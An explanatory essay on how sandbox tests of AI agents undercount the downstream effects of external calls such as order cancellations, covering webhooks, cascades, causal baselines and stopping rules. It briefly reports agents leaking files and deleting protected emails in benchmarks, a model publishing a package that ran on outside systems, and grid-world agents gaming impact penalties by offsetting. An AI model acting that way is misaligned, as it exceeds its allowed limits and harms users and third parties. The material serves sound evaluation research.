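# Downstream effects of AI agents' external actions, and how far sandbox tests undercount them

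## What a sandbox records when an agent calls an outside service

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a tool as a function that takes specific inputs and produces outputs through predefined operations, such as a database query. Some tools only read data. Others can change something in a service outside the agent's own environment, such as a mail server or a shop's order system, and a request to make such a change is an external call. The call's downstream effects are the consequences that follow after it has returned. For example, a customer might read an email the agent sent and phone the shop, or a second computer system might copy the change and act on it.

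Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a bounded and instrumented environment where stand-ins replace outside services. The sandbox keeps a good record of what the agent requested but usually shows very little of what those requests would have caused. This is a problem for anyone who uses sandbox results to estimate how much damage the agent could do.

### One call, from request to aftermath

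On Shopify, a platform for running online shops, a single call to cancel an order can also refund the customer, restock the goods and send the customer a notice. Shopify's *orderCancel* documentation lists fields for how to refund the customer, whether to restock and whether to send the notice, as well as for the order and the reason for cancelling it.

Shopify refuses some cancellation requests, for instance when the order has a return in progress. Its reply to the others is easy to misread. In the sample in Shopify's *Cancel an order*, the reply consists of a job number, an empty list of errors and the field "done": false. The order may well still be open at this point, because Shopify cancels it afterwards in a background job. Shopify's *Order Cancel Job Result* (2026) describes the separate object where software has to look up the job's current status and any errors.

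Web services commonly reply to a request before completing it. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard that governs web requests, includes a reply code, 202, for a request that a server has accepted but not yet completed. It calls this reply "intentionally noncommittal". The server may never act on the request, and HTTP cannot send a second code when the work finishes.

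A successful cancellation can have results that are hard to predict from the request. According to Shopify, if a shop has closed the storage location that held the goods for an unpaid order, cancelling the order does not return the goods to stock anywhere, even if the request asked for that. The cancellation succeeds, but the goods become unavailable.

The messages that follow do not pass through the agent, and neither the agent nor the tester sees them. Shopify can send notice of the cancellation through a webhook, an automatic message that one service sends to another when an event occurs. ESW's *Order and Item-Level Cancellations*, a guide for shops that use Shopify with the e-commerce company ESW's order system, tells developers to listen for this webhook and cancel the order in ESW's system as well. It also warns that both systems can send the same message more than once. HotWax Commerce's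 *order cancellations* guide, written for a different order system, says that Shopify's webhooks are not always reliable and recommends adding a scheduled job, so the cancellation may reach that system at once or only at the next scheduled run.

If we number the steps, or hops, the call is hop 0, whatever it directly triggers is hop 1, whatever that triggers is hop 2, and so on.

An agent's action moves beyond automatic rollback very early in this sequence. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's outward actions until it has checked the task as a whole. The paper defines a side effect as having "committed" when it becomes durable or externally visible and can no longer be rolled back automatically. An external effect commits when the software dispatches it to a service, a user, a network endpoint or an API (the interface through which programs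 make requests of a service). In the Shopify case, this happens before the reply and well before any webhook.

Restoring the agent's own machine does not undo what the agent has done to an outside service. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) built a sandbox that rolls files back after a failed command, but concedes that no file snapshot can "un-send" an HTTP request. Yan proposes a compensating action instead. If the agent started a cloud server by mistake, the sandbox should tell the cloud provider to shut it down. This works only when an opposite action exists, and Shopify, for example, warns that a cancelled order can never return to its original state.

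### Four kinds of test environment

The stand-in can be another language model. The tester gives it a description of the tool, the agent sends its request, and the second model writes a reply that the real tool might have given. Ruan and colleagues pioneered this method with ToolEmu, published in 2024. GPT-4 simulated 311 tools from 36 toolkits across 144 test cases, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) also used ToolEmu for safety tests, in an adversarial mode where the emulator sets up situations that make the agent more likely to fail. Ren and colleagues trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate more than 20,000 tools, aiming for replies that were correctly formatted, sensible and consistent with earlier turns.

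All of those aims concern the reply. After the call, the sandbox has only a transcript of the request and some plausible text from the emulator. That text may say that the customer has received a notice, but there is no customer, and nothing makes the emulator write the same sentence on the next run.

A coded mock is simpler. It is a program that returns a reply in the right format and does little else. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of agents that assign work to subordinate agents, uses a similar set-up. In one task, the subordinate had to build a port scanner, a program that probes computers for open network connections. The sandbox answered each tool call with a synthetic reply in valid format, and the run continued as if the call had succeeded, but no packets were sent. The tester learns which tools the agent chose and what it tried to do with them.

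Mocks can also keep some state. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to build tools for 1,072 test scenarios that update a running record as the agent acts. In one scenario, an agent handling building permits moves a permit to final closeout after a simulated user presses for speed, even though a fire-safety inspection is still pending. The log records a critical-risk action with two flags, one for a changed state and one for the use of a forbidden tool. That is enough to judge the agent, but the log has no field for whether people moved into the building or whether an inspector caught the mistake first.

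Stateful replicas go much further. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the programming interfaces of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, each with its own database. They call these replicas "mock services", so the labels in this field need some care. They checked the replicas against requests and replies recorded from real accounts and fixed 11 recurring classes of bug. To score a run, they compare the database before and after the task, which shows, for example, whether an email went to the right recipient or whether the agent deleted something it should have protected.

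Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, did something similar for Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and they spell out mathematically what a replica has to reproduce. They treat a service as a function

f : (r, S) → (S′, O)

where r is the request, S is the state of the service beforehand, S′ is the state afterwards and O is the output that the agent sees. A replica is good enough if it gives the same S′ and O as the real service for every request that the test tasks use. The scoring then lists every row that the run added, deleted or modified. If the task does not account for a change, the agent fails, with exceptions only for fields such as timestamps.

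That check is strict about side effects within the database but does not cover any outside it. Pysklo and colleagues class notifications, along with analytics and caching, as internal side effects that are "irrelevant for evaluation". This is reasonable for scoring whether the agent did the task, but it excludes what a study of downstream effects needs to observe. A real service has a third output, E, which consists of the messages it sends to other systems and to people. Hop 1 starts from these messages, and a replica can match the real service perfectly on S′ and O without sending any of them.

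The replicas in *ClawsBench* have the same gap for a different reason. Each service runs as an isolated process and shares no state with the others, so a calendar invitation cannot generate an email in anyone's inbox.

Sandboxes also leave out the passage of time. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) describes the standard practice for testing workplace agents, in which testers fill a fictitious company account with data, freeze it into one snapshot and grade the agent against that. The paper objects that such a test cannot place an agent just after a change to show how it reacts. The frozen snapshot also prevents testers from seeing what happens after the agent's own changes, because time in the sandbox stops when the agent finishes.

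The last option is supervised access to the real service. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different project from *ClawsBench*, gives agents 153 tasks on 144 live websites, such as making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs. A human first completes each task and identifies the final request, the one that would place the order or submit the application. When the agent sends that request, the test software copies its contents and blocks it. The testers keep a video, screenshots, the network traffic, the agent's messages and its browser actions. In validation runs by humans, the software blocked the final request every time.

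This method is the most realistic of the four up to hop 0, but it can't show any later effects because the request never reaches the service. Zhang and colleagues had to exclude tasks whose side effects they could not contain by blocking one final request, including those with chains of irreversible intermediate steps. The excluded tasks are plausibly the ones with the longest aftermath.

Some benchmarks let calls through to live services, but even these may record little about the effects. According to Pysklo and colleagues, a method by Bandlamudi and colleagues compares the replies of live enterprise services with the expected replies, but does not check whether the intended change took place or whether something unrelated changed. The downstream effects of such a call are real, but a tester who keeps only the replies learns no more about them than a mock would have shown.

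### Why testers avoid real services

Real services are slow and charge money. Ren and colleagues give the example of a web search service that takes 2 to 3 seconds per query and may cap users at 100 queries a minute. Training an agent by trial and error can take millions of calls, and a million calls would take about a week at that cap. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) calls real services expensive and unstable, and replaces the whole environment, including the user, with a language model. For safety tests, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* gives a time of about 15 minutes for emulation and about 8 hours for a real sandbox.

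Live websites change from day to day, so one agent may do better than another because the site changed between their runs. A replica starts every run from the same state, which makes the comparison fair.

With their full set of instructions and aids, the agents in *ClawsBench* took unsafe actions at rates of 7 to 33%. Each of 11 combinations of model and software ran 24 safety tasks five times under those conditions, so even the lowest rate works out to roughly 90 unsafe actions, such as leaking confidential files or deleting protected emails. On live accounts, people would have had to deal with each of them. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) sensibly advises testing agents against emulated services before granting them real access.

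A sandbox protects outsiders from an agent's mistakes, but it also prevents testers from observing the harm those mistakes would have caused. For example, testers can't observe how a customer reacts to a wrongful cancellation unless someone wrongfully cancels a real customer's order.

### An invented example: 40 cancelled orders

In this invented example, a shop asks its agent to tidy up the order records. The agent mistakes 40 live orders for abandoned ones and cancels them.

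What a tester would find in the log depends on the environment:

| Environment | Log after the mistake |
|---|---|
| Language model plays the order system | 40 requests and 40 written replies, perhaps with a remark about refunds |
| Coded mock | 40 requests and 40 success replies |
| Stateful replica | 40 order records, changed from open to cancelled |
| Live shop with blocked requests | The requests that the software caught; every order is still open |

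Suppose that the tester used the stateful replica, so the sandbox logs 40 changed records. This is correct as far as it goes.

In the real shop, each cancellation fires three webhooks. One triggers an email to the customer, one releases the reserved stock for others to buy, and one starts a refund. These are hop 1. Each refund then creates an entry in the shop's accounts, which is hop 2. The three webhooks are an assumption about how this shop has connected its systems. On Shopify, the refund, restocking and customer notice are options within the cancellation request, and the notice is off by default, so a different shop could easily have more or fewer hops.

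Most of the downstream effects happen after the agent has finished its task, but the sandbox log ends at the 40 records. The log therefore doesn't show what follows the call or how much of it the test missed.

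## Which later events count as effects of the agent's action

The log of the invented shop ends with 40 cancelled orders. Not everything that happens at the shop afterwards is due to the agent. Suppose the agent cancels the orders on a Monday, and five of the customers were going to cancel on Thursday anyway. On Tuesday, the shop has 40 more cancelled orders than it would have had without the mistake, but by Friday the difference has fallen to 35.

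Both numbers come from comparing what happened with a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. A downstream effect is a difference from the baseline that appears after the call has returned. The result depends on when the tester makes the comparison and which baseline the tester picks.

### A definition from insurance

Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that insurers charge for an agent's risky actions one at a time, before the agent takes them. (This is not the Chen of the Cordon paper.) The proposal needs a rule for which actions to charge for, so Chen separates the agent's internal state from the external state that the insurance contract names, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and legal commitments. An action a "bears side effects" if it meets two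 conditions:

1. P(external state at t+1 | do(a)) differs from P(external state at t+1 | do(nothing)) for at least one item that the contract names.
2. The agent cannot reverse the change alone, freely and instantly, within time and cost limits that the contract sets.

The "do" means that we compare a world where someone makes the action happen with one where the agent does nothing. An action can meet the first condition even if it only makes a change more likely, because the condition compares probabilities. Cancelling a Shopify order meets both conditions, but the agent's private reasoning never does, because it changes nothing outside the agent.

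This definition works well for a contract but leaves some gaps for a full count. If the contract doesn't name the shop's reputation, damage to that reputation can't make an action qualify. Read literally, the second condition also exempts a wrong price on the shop's website if the agent could correct it at once, even though customers may order at that price before the agent notices. The first condition covers only effects one step after the action.

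Later consequences come in when Chen sets the charge:

c(a) = ρ(L | do(a)) − ρ(L | do(a⁰))

Here L is the total loss by the end of the period, ρ is a risk measure that turns a range of possible losses into one number, and a⁰ is a "safe default", the least committing action that serves the same intent. The safe default is saving a draft instead of sending an email, or drafting a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. The contract sets the safe default for each action in advance so that the operator can't pick a favorable comparison after seeing the price.

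The definition and the charge use different baselines. Compared with doing nothing, the agent in the shop caused 40 cancellations (leaving aside the five customers). If the baseline is instead an agent that drafts the 40 cancellations for a manager, and the manager would have carelessly approved four of them, then acting directly made a difference to only 36 orders.

Chen suggests estimating the losses with a sandbox simulator, a causal model or past logs. If the simulator stops at hop 0, the charge will omit the same consequences as the sandbox.

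The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna defined "side effect" more narrowly in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, as an impact that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. A payment the user asked for has side effects in Chen's sense but is not a side effect in Krakovna's. Downstream effects include both wanted and unwanted effects.

### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared several baselines in small simulated grid worlds. They wanted to train agents to avoid needless damage, so they subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

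r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

where s is the state the agent brought about, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world before the agent started. This works if only the agent changes the world, as is roughly true in a frozen sandbox. It goes wrong when other people act too. In one of the grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human, who eats it. Compared with the starting state, the eaten sushi looks like damage. Under two of the three distance measures tested, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt before the human could eat. A tester who compared a real shop's database before and after an agent's run would make a similar mistake by counting orders that customers had cancelled themselves as effects of the agent's actions.

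The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The human eats the sushi in both worlds, so there is nothing to penalize. But in another grid world, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation. When trained with some of the distance measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

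Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. It is a problem for training but much less of one for a tester who only counts effects, because the count doesn't reward or penalize the agent. The tester can record a rescued vase as a good effect.

To prevent offsetting, the researchers used a stepwise baseline, which supposes that the agent skipped only its latest action. The trouble is that this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose that the agent now puts a vase on the belt, does nothing more, and the vase falls off two steps later:

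| Time | What happened | Agent never acted | Agent skipped only its latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the action | Intact, on the belt | Intact, off the belt | Intact, off the belt |
| One step later | Intact, on the belt | Intact, off the belt | Intact, on the belt |
| Two steps later | Broken | Intact, off the belt | Broken |

When the vase breaks, the agent's latest "action" was to stand still, so the vase also breaks in the stepwise baseline and the comparison doesn't count the breakage as an effect. The comparison can also miss a refund that arrives three days after the agent's call to cancel an order, because the refund would have arrived whether or not the agent did anything on the third day.

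The repair is to run both worlds forward from the moment of the action, with the agent idle in each. The vase breaks in one run and survives in the other. Comparing the two runs at a single later time is easy, but it misses anything that happens after that time. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add up the differences over all later times and give each step less weight than the one before. Suppose that an intact vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0, and that each step's weight is γ times the previous step's. With the weights scaled to sum to 1, the run with the unbroken vase scores 1. The run where the vase breaks after two steps scores

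(1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ²

so the effect of the action is γ². If γ is 0.9, this comes to 0.81. If the same vase took 20 steps to break, the effect would be 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The vase is just as broken in both cases, so a tester who wants to know the full damage should not discount it like this.

Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), pointed out in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the stepwise baseline can give odd results even with the forward runs. Suppose a car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. If the car does nothing further, it will hit the pedestrian, so the forward run counts the death against the decision to accelerate. The agent is penalised for this even if it later brakes and nobody dies. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent is not penalised again for hitting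 them and would probably be penalised for braking. Krakovna recommends returning to the inaction baseline and designing the reward to discourage bad offsetting.

That is also the better choice for counting downstream effects, because it gives one total for everything the agent did, including its corrections. If the agent wrongly cancels an order and then arranges a replacement, the tester sees the customer's final position as well as any trouble in between. Running two worlds forward is still useful for finding out what one particular call did.

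To compare an agent's action with doing nothing, someone has to decide what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car makes no difference to the outcome and isn't penalized. Similarly, if an agent that processes a shop's orders stops, no customer gets anything. A more useful baseline might be the work of the clerk who would otherwise do the job.

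Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a more radical baseline, a world where nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. They point out that literally everything the AI does, or doesn't do, changes the future, and that the changes compound. Their remedy is to describe the world by a very large number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their measures of impact is

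R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

where V is a full set of values for these facts and the maximum runs over all possible worlds. If switching on the AI hardly changes the probability of any set of values, its impact is low.

Suppose an AI makes breakfast for an undecided voter on the day of a very close election. Because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice rather than Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the breakfast had a large effect, but they don't call it high impact, because nobody could have predicted it and many other small events could have swung the result. The apricots might matter to a historian of the election, but a tester who wants to predict what an agent will do next year can ignore them, since the next breakfast is just as likely to help Bob.

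### When another person chooses to act

In these grid worlds, effects mostly travel by conveyor belt. After a real call, many of them depend on what other people decide to do. A common argument says that the agent's part ends at that point:

1. People answer for a harm only if their own action caused it.
2. If a second person freely and deliberately brings about the harm, that person's act is the cause, and earlier acts are only background.
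3. The person who received the agent's message acted freely and deliberately.
4. So whoever runs the agent does not answer for what the recipient did.
5. A test should count only the harms that the agent's operator answers for.
6. So the test can stop at the first human choice.

In law, being liable for harm is not the same as causing it. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, employers can be liable for harm that their employees cause, and owners for the bite of a dangerous dog. Causing harm isn't enough for liability either, because the conduct must also be of a kind that the law treats as grounds for it. According to the same entry, modern law holds only humans and organizations responsible. On that view, the question for an AI agent is always whether some person or company is responsible for what it did.

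The premise about free and deliberate acts has better support. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote a classic book on causation in law, defended a version of it on the common-sense ground that people explain an event by looking for whatever was abnormal or deliberate. Honoré added that people's sense of who they are depends on limiting causes in some such way. A student who passes an exam needed parents, teachers and perhaps a doctor, but if they all share equally in the success, it no longer belongs especially to the student.

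Critics reply that the line is too vague to settle hard cases. Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian and the hospital then gives the wrong treatment. Rather than debate whether the treatment was abnormal enough to break the causal chain, the critics would ask who should bear the risk of bad treatment. They also doubt that a rule for explaining events is a good rule for assigning responsibility. This second criticism seems right to me, though not in every case. It applies here because a tester is neither explaining events nor assigning responsibility.

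Even if Hart and Honoré are right, the harm would not have happened without the earlier act. For this reason, the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a later actor as breaking a chain that would otherwise exist. The break affects who is liable but doesn't change the size of the difference from the baseline.

The premise that the recipient acted freely and deliberately also fails more often than one might expect. Under Anglo-American law, according to the same entry, a later actor breaks the causal chain only by acting voluntarily, without coercion, independently of any motive the first party supplied, and with serious fault, which usually means intending the harm. A warehouse worker who ships goods to the wrong address because the agent's email gave that address fails at least two of these conditions, since the email supplied the motive and the worker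 meant no harm.

Some courts ask instead whether the first party could have foreseen the later act. If an agent sends 1,000 customers the wrong bank account number, some will predictably pay into that account, although nobody can tell in advance which ones. Under this test, the operator is still responsible even though each customer freely chose to pay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that foreseeability is a test of fault, and often a redundant one. If someone was careless because a harm was easy to foresee, asking again whether it was foreseeable adds nothing. A related test limits liability to the kind of harm that made the act careless. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts someone's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death falls outside that risk. These objections are sensible in court, but a tester can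 use foreseeability just to predict how many people will pay.

Causing an effect, being responsible for it and having to count it are separate matters, so the premise that a test should count only the effects the operator is responsible for is the weakest of all. A dog's owner may be responsible for a bite without having caused it. A railway that delays a train may cause its destruction by a flood, in the sense that the train would have missed the flood if it had run on time, without being liable for the coincidence. What a tester has to count depends on the purpose of the test. An estimate of how much damage an agent would do in the real world has to include other people's predictable choices, whoever is to blame for them.

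Comparison with a baseline can also miss a cause. Suppose two agents cancel the same order at the same moment. If either had not acted, the other would still have cancelled the order, so removing just one agent from the baseline shows no difference. The same problem arises in law when two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. One solution is to treat something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. A tester can get a similar result by adding a baseline where neither agent acts.

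Tracing records from one event to the next has the opposite weakness. Cordon, by Chen and colleagues, links two events whenever information or state from one influences the other, and follows those links through the whole task. This method could find candidate downstream effects, but it would also link the cancellations to a weekly sales report that the shop was going to send anyway, when only the changed figures in that report are an effect.

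### A refusal, a program and a journalist

Suppose an agent emails a clerk and asks for payment of a forged $5,000 invoice, and the clerk refuses. The company pays nothing on the invoice, so a count of realized harm should not include the $5,000. The email still had effects, such as the time the clerk spent on it and any investigation that followed.

Counting expected harm gives a different result. If one clerk in ten would have paid, sending the email carried an expected loss of $500. Under Chen's approach, the charge would be $500 whatever this clerk did, provided the risk measure is a plain average and the safe default is an unsent draft. If a tester sees one clerk refuse and records zero harm, that result depends as much on the clerk's judgement as on the agent's behaviour.

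Automatic programs are an easier case because nobody makes a new choice. When a webhook triggers a refund, even someone who fully accepts the argument about free choice should count the refund. It doesn't matter much if the shop had set up the program badly. The law similarly holds that a wrongdoer takes the victim as he finds him, including any unusual weakness the victim already had. If an outsider deliberately tampers with the program after the agent's call, responsibility may pass to the outsider, but the call is still one of the causes.

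Suppose a journalist reports the 40 cancellations and some readers stop buying from the shop. The journalist chose to write the story, but an accurate report is not the kind of seriously wrongful act that breaks the chain of causation in law. The lost sales are a downstream effect if they would not have happened without the cancellations.

The harder problem is that the story may be more about the AI than about the orders. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the mere fact of an AI having done something might be "reported, passed on, commented upon", and go on to affect economic policy or the development of AI. A tester can separate the effects of the cancellations from those of the AI's involvement by using a second baseline in which a human clerk makes the same 40 mistakes. Any sales the shop would also have lost with the clerk are due to the cancellations. The remaining losses are due to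 the public's interest in AI, and may well shrink as such mistakes become less newsworthy.

### Where to stop counting

Effects have no natural end, so every count needs a stopping rule. Legal stopping rules include the old common-law rule that a death counted as homicide only if it occurred within a year and a day of the act. A tester could stop recording after 24 hours or 30 days.

A time limit is easy to apply but leaves out slow effects, such as a customer disputing a refund two months later. It can also make the count too high. In the shop, a count that ends on Tuesday includes the five customers who would have cancelled on Thursday anyway.

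Other rules go by the number of causal steps between an action and an effect. Some American courts once held that a railway whose sparks set fire to a town was liable only for the houses that the sparks lit directly, not for those that caught fire from other houses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the rule's purpose was to protect a young industry from ruinous claims, not to identify which houses the railway had burned.

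In the invented shop, a one-hop rule would count the 120 events that the webhooks triggered but omit the 40 accounting entries. It would also give different counts for the same damage in different shops, because the number of hops depends on how each shop has connected its systems. How much a hop limit misses depends on how the effects branch, which the next section covers.

The remaining option is to stop counting effects once they become too small to matter. This matches the legal idea that causal influence "peters out" with distance. In Armstrong and Levinstein's extreme version, a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little impact.

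Setting a minimum size for the effects that count leaves out small effects that add up. If the tester ignores effects under $100, 40 wrong refunds of $50 go uncounted, although they total $2,000. Armstrong and Levinstein see the same danger in a series of low-impact AIs whose decisions together have a large impact.

Chen deals with this by charging for each action according to the running total of exposure. Suppose the charge for a total exposure of E dollars is E²/100,000. A single $50 refund costs 2.5 cents, so 40 refunds would cost $1 if the insurer priced each one separately. They cost $40 when priced on the running total, and splitting them into smaller refunds doesn't change that. The protection holds only within one unit of account, such as one company over one rolling period, so the contract also has to cover actions that the operator spreads across sessions or proxy agents.

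A size limit also has a practical drawback, because a small effect can lead to a large one. For example, an email to one customer can have a much larger effect if the customer forwards it to a journalist. It is safer to set a long time limit, trace every effect within it, and apply any size limit only to the totals.

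## Effects that spread through webhooks and other automation

Most of what happens next to the 40 cancelled orders is automatic. Software at the shop and at the companies it works with responds to each cancellation according to existing rules. These effects are the easiest kind to trace because the rules are written down and computers keep logs, but a tester still has to know where to look.

### How one event triggers the next

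The simplest piece of automation is the trigger-action rule. *SAFECHAIN* (2019), a study of how attackers could exploit such rules, gives their form as "IF trigger, THEN action". For example, a rule might turn on the light if a sensor detects someone in a room. People set up these rules on platforms such as IFTTT ("if this, then that"), which connects devices and online services from different companies. In 2015, IFTTT had more than a million users and ran 600 million rules a month.

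A chain forms when one rule's action triggers another rule. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule that saves every incoming email attachment to the user's cloud folder. If the user's devices all sync with that folder, a malicious attachment ends up on each of them. An agent that sent the email would have made one call. Saving the file is hop 1, and the copies on the devices are hop 2.

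Webhooks also link companies, but the receiving company decides what to do with the message, and the sender may never learn what it did. Scheduled jobs add a delay. If a warehouse's software checks for changes only at midnight, a cancellation at 9 a.m. has no effect there until 15 hours later, long after most tests have ended.

Package installers can spread an effect to strangers' computers. A package is code that programmers publish for others to use, and many computers download and run new packages automatically. If an agent publishes a harmful package, those computers can run it without any further action by the agent. During one test, an AI model published a package that ran on outside systems.

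Another agent can also cause the next event in the chain. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent systems, that calls can cascade to further tools and agents, and that one agent's faulty reply can spread to others. These effects are harder to trace than a webhook's because a webhook program handles the same message the same way every time, while a second agent may cancel an order on one run and only ask a question on the next.

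Large companies use much more automation than households. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, support requests and user accounts. The test system had more than 4,000 business rules, which make immediate changes to the database, and 55 workflows, which carry out longer processes.

Two of the workflows form a chain that can make an agent fail even when it does nothing obviously wrong. The agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to a user whose security clearance is just high enough for both. After the first assignment, the user has more than three items, so a workflow lowers the user's clearance by one level. That change triggers a second workflow, which takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the user now has, but the agent sees only that its calls succeeded.

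In another example, a single request to update a record led to 88 logged changes in four database tables. Three of the tables, judging by their names, hold performance measurements and service deadlines, so many of the changes are probably bookkeeping that nobody would notice.

Gupta and colleagues also showed agents the audit log, a list of every change to the database. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then completed 30% of the tasks without breaking a constraint, up from 4% when it saw only the replies to its calls. GPT-5.1 went from 2% to 14%. Newer models may well do better than these two from 2025, but the gains suggest that the replies left out much of what the agents needed to know.

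### The 40 cancelled orders as a graph

Drawing a chain like this as a directed graph makes it easier to count. Each event is a point, and an arrow runs from each event to every event it directly triggered. An event's hop number is the number of arrows on the shortest path to it from the agent's call.

For the invented shop, the graph contains 200 events:

| Hop | Events | Number | Share of all events up to this hop |
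|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cancellations | 40 | 20% |
| 1 | Customer emails, stock releases and refunds | 120 | 80% |
| 2 | Entries in the accounts | 40 | 100% |

A sandbox that logs only the cancellations therefore holds 40 of 200 events, or 20%.

That figure depends on what counts as one event. If the accounting software enters one daily total instead of 40 separate refunds, there are 161 events and the sandbox log holds 25% of them. A tester who counts each line of an audit log as an event may get a much lower figure. Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, found that when a ServiceNow rule creates one new record, the audit log shows 7 to 12 changes. At that rate, the 40 separate accounting entries would take up 280 to 480 lines, and the sandbox's share would fall to between 6% and 9%, even though the same things happened in the shop.

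The count also doesn't measure how much each event matters. An accountant can correct a wrong entry in a minute, but if the shop releases the last item in stock and another customer buys it, the first customer may never get it.

Cascades with the same number of events can have different shapes. In CascadeBench, a benchmark by Nair and colleagues, one action sets off three to seven business rules. In a flat cascade, the action triggers all the rules directly. In a linear cascade, each rule reacts to a change that an earlier rule made. With seven rules, a log that stops at the first hop would capture all of them in a flat cascade but only one in a linear cascade.

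Two events can lead to the same effect. If a cancellation and its refund both trigger an update to the same sales report, and the software combines the two updates into one, the tester should count that update once.

### Retries, duplicates and loops

A program that sends a webhook normally waits for a receipt. If none comes, the message may have been lost, or only the receipt, so the program usually sends the message again. This is one reason for the duplicates that ESW's guide warns about.

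Suppose that every message arrives but 10% of the receipts get lost, and that the sender resends each message until it gets a receipt. Each message then needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.1) deliveries, or about 1.11, so the shop's 120 webhooks become about 133 deliveries. If the receiving programs recognize repeats, the extra 13 do nothing, and a tester who counts deliveries will overcount the effects. If the refund program doesn't recognize them, some customers get their money back twice. A mock that always replies instantly never triggers a retry, so a tester who uses one won't find out whether the refund program recognizes repeats.

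Loops are more dangerous. Suppose the shop's system copies every change to the warehouse's system, which copies every change back. Unless one of them detects that a returning change is its own, a single cancellation can be copied back and forth until somebody notices or one of the services imposes a limit.

A graph of systems would show this loop as a circle, so the hops can't be numbered beyond the first round. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for how banks could manage the risks of AI agents, solve this by giving each agent in a loop a separate copy for each round. Each copy points to the next, up to a fixed maximum. This works for counting effects too, because an event can only trigger later events. But the tester has to know the real maximum. If the graph allows for 10 rounds and the shop's systems would go through 10,000, the graph leaves out nearly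 all of the effects.

### Finding the links

To draw the graph, a tester needs to know which rules the company has switched on. Nair and colleagues express this by writing the next state of a system as a draw from

P(next state | current state, action, c)

where c is the company's configuration, meaning all its rules, workflows and approval policies. So the same call can have different effects even at one company, before and after an administrator edits a rule.

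They then tested how well language models could predict which database fields an action would change. The tables were invented, so the models couldn't rely on having seen them in training. The score was the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of changes in either the prediction or the real log. For cascades that crossed from one table to another, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.04 without the relevant rules in the prompt, and the other six models scored zero. With them, all seven scored between 0.64 and 0.70.

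When a language model simulates the outside service in a sandbox, it can't determine how many webhooks an action fires unless the tester supplies the shop's actual configuration. A cancellation might fire three webhooks at one shop and five at another. Without the configuration, the model can write a plausible chain of events, but the number of events may be wrong. A more capable model wouldn't fix this, because the information isn't in the prompt.

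Reading the rules doesn't always reveal their effects either. When two rules wrote different values to the same field and the result depended on which ran last, the models scored only 0.55 to 0.60, even though they could read the rules. Some results also depend on timing inside the software and show up only when the rules run.

Running the real automation and recording it is more reliable. Nair and colleagues did this to get the correct answers for their benchmark. They carried out each action on a live ServiceNow system set up for testing, then reset the system before the next one. The platform's audit log recorded which fields changed, and a second log traced each change to the rule that caused it. Together, the logs supply the graph's events and arrows.

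A sandbox built this way can record automated effects very well, but only within one platform, because few companies would let outsiders test how their accounting systems respond to a webhook.

A record of the links can also help agents. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes a ledger of hidden rules, side effects, and the changes the agent has evidence for. With this method, four language models achieved the highest rates of safe task completion on the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues. A tester could use such a ledger as a first draft of the graph.

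### The branching calculation

Sometimes the full graph is out of reach and the tester needs a rough estimate of what lies beyond the log. Suppose that each event directly triggers m others on average, and that m is the same at every hop. One call then leads to m events at hop 1, m² at hop 2, and mᵏ at hop k. If m is below 1, the total per call, including the call itself, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

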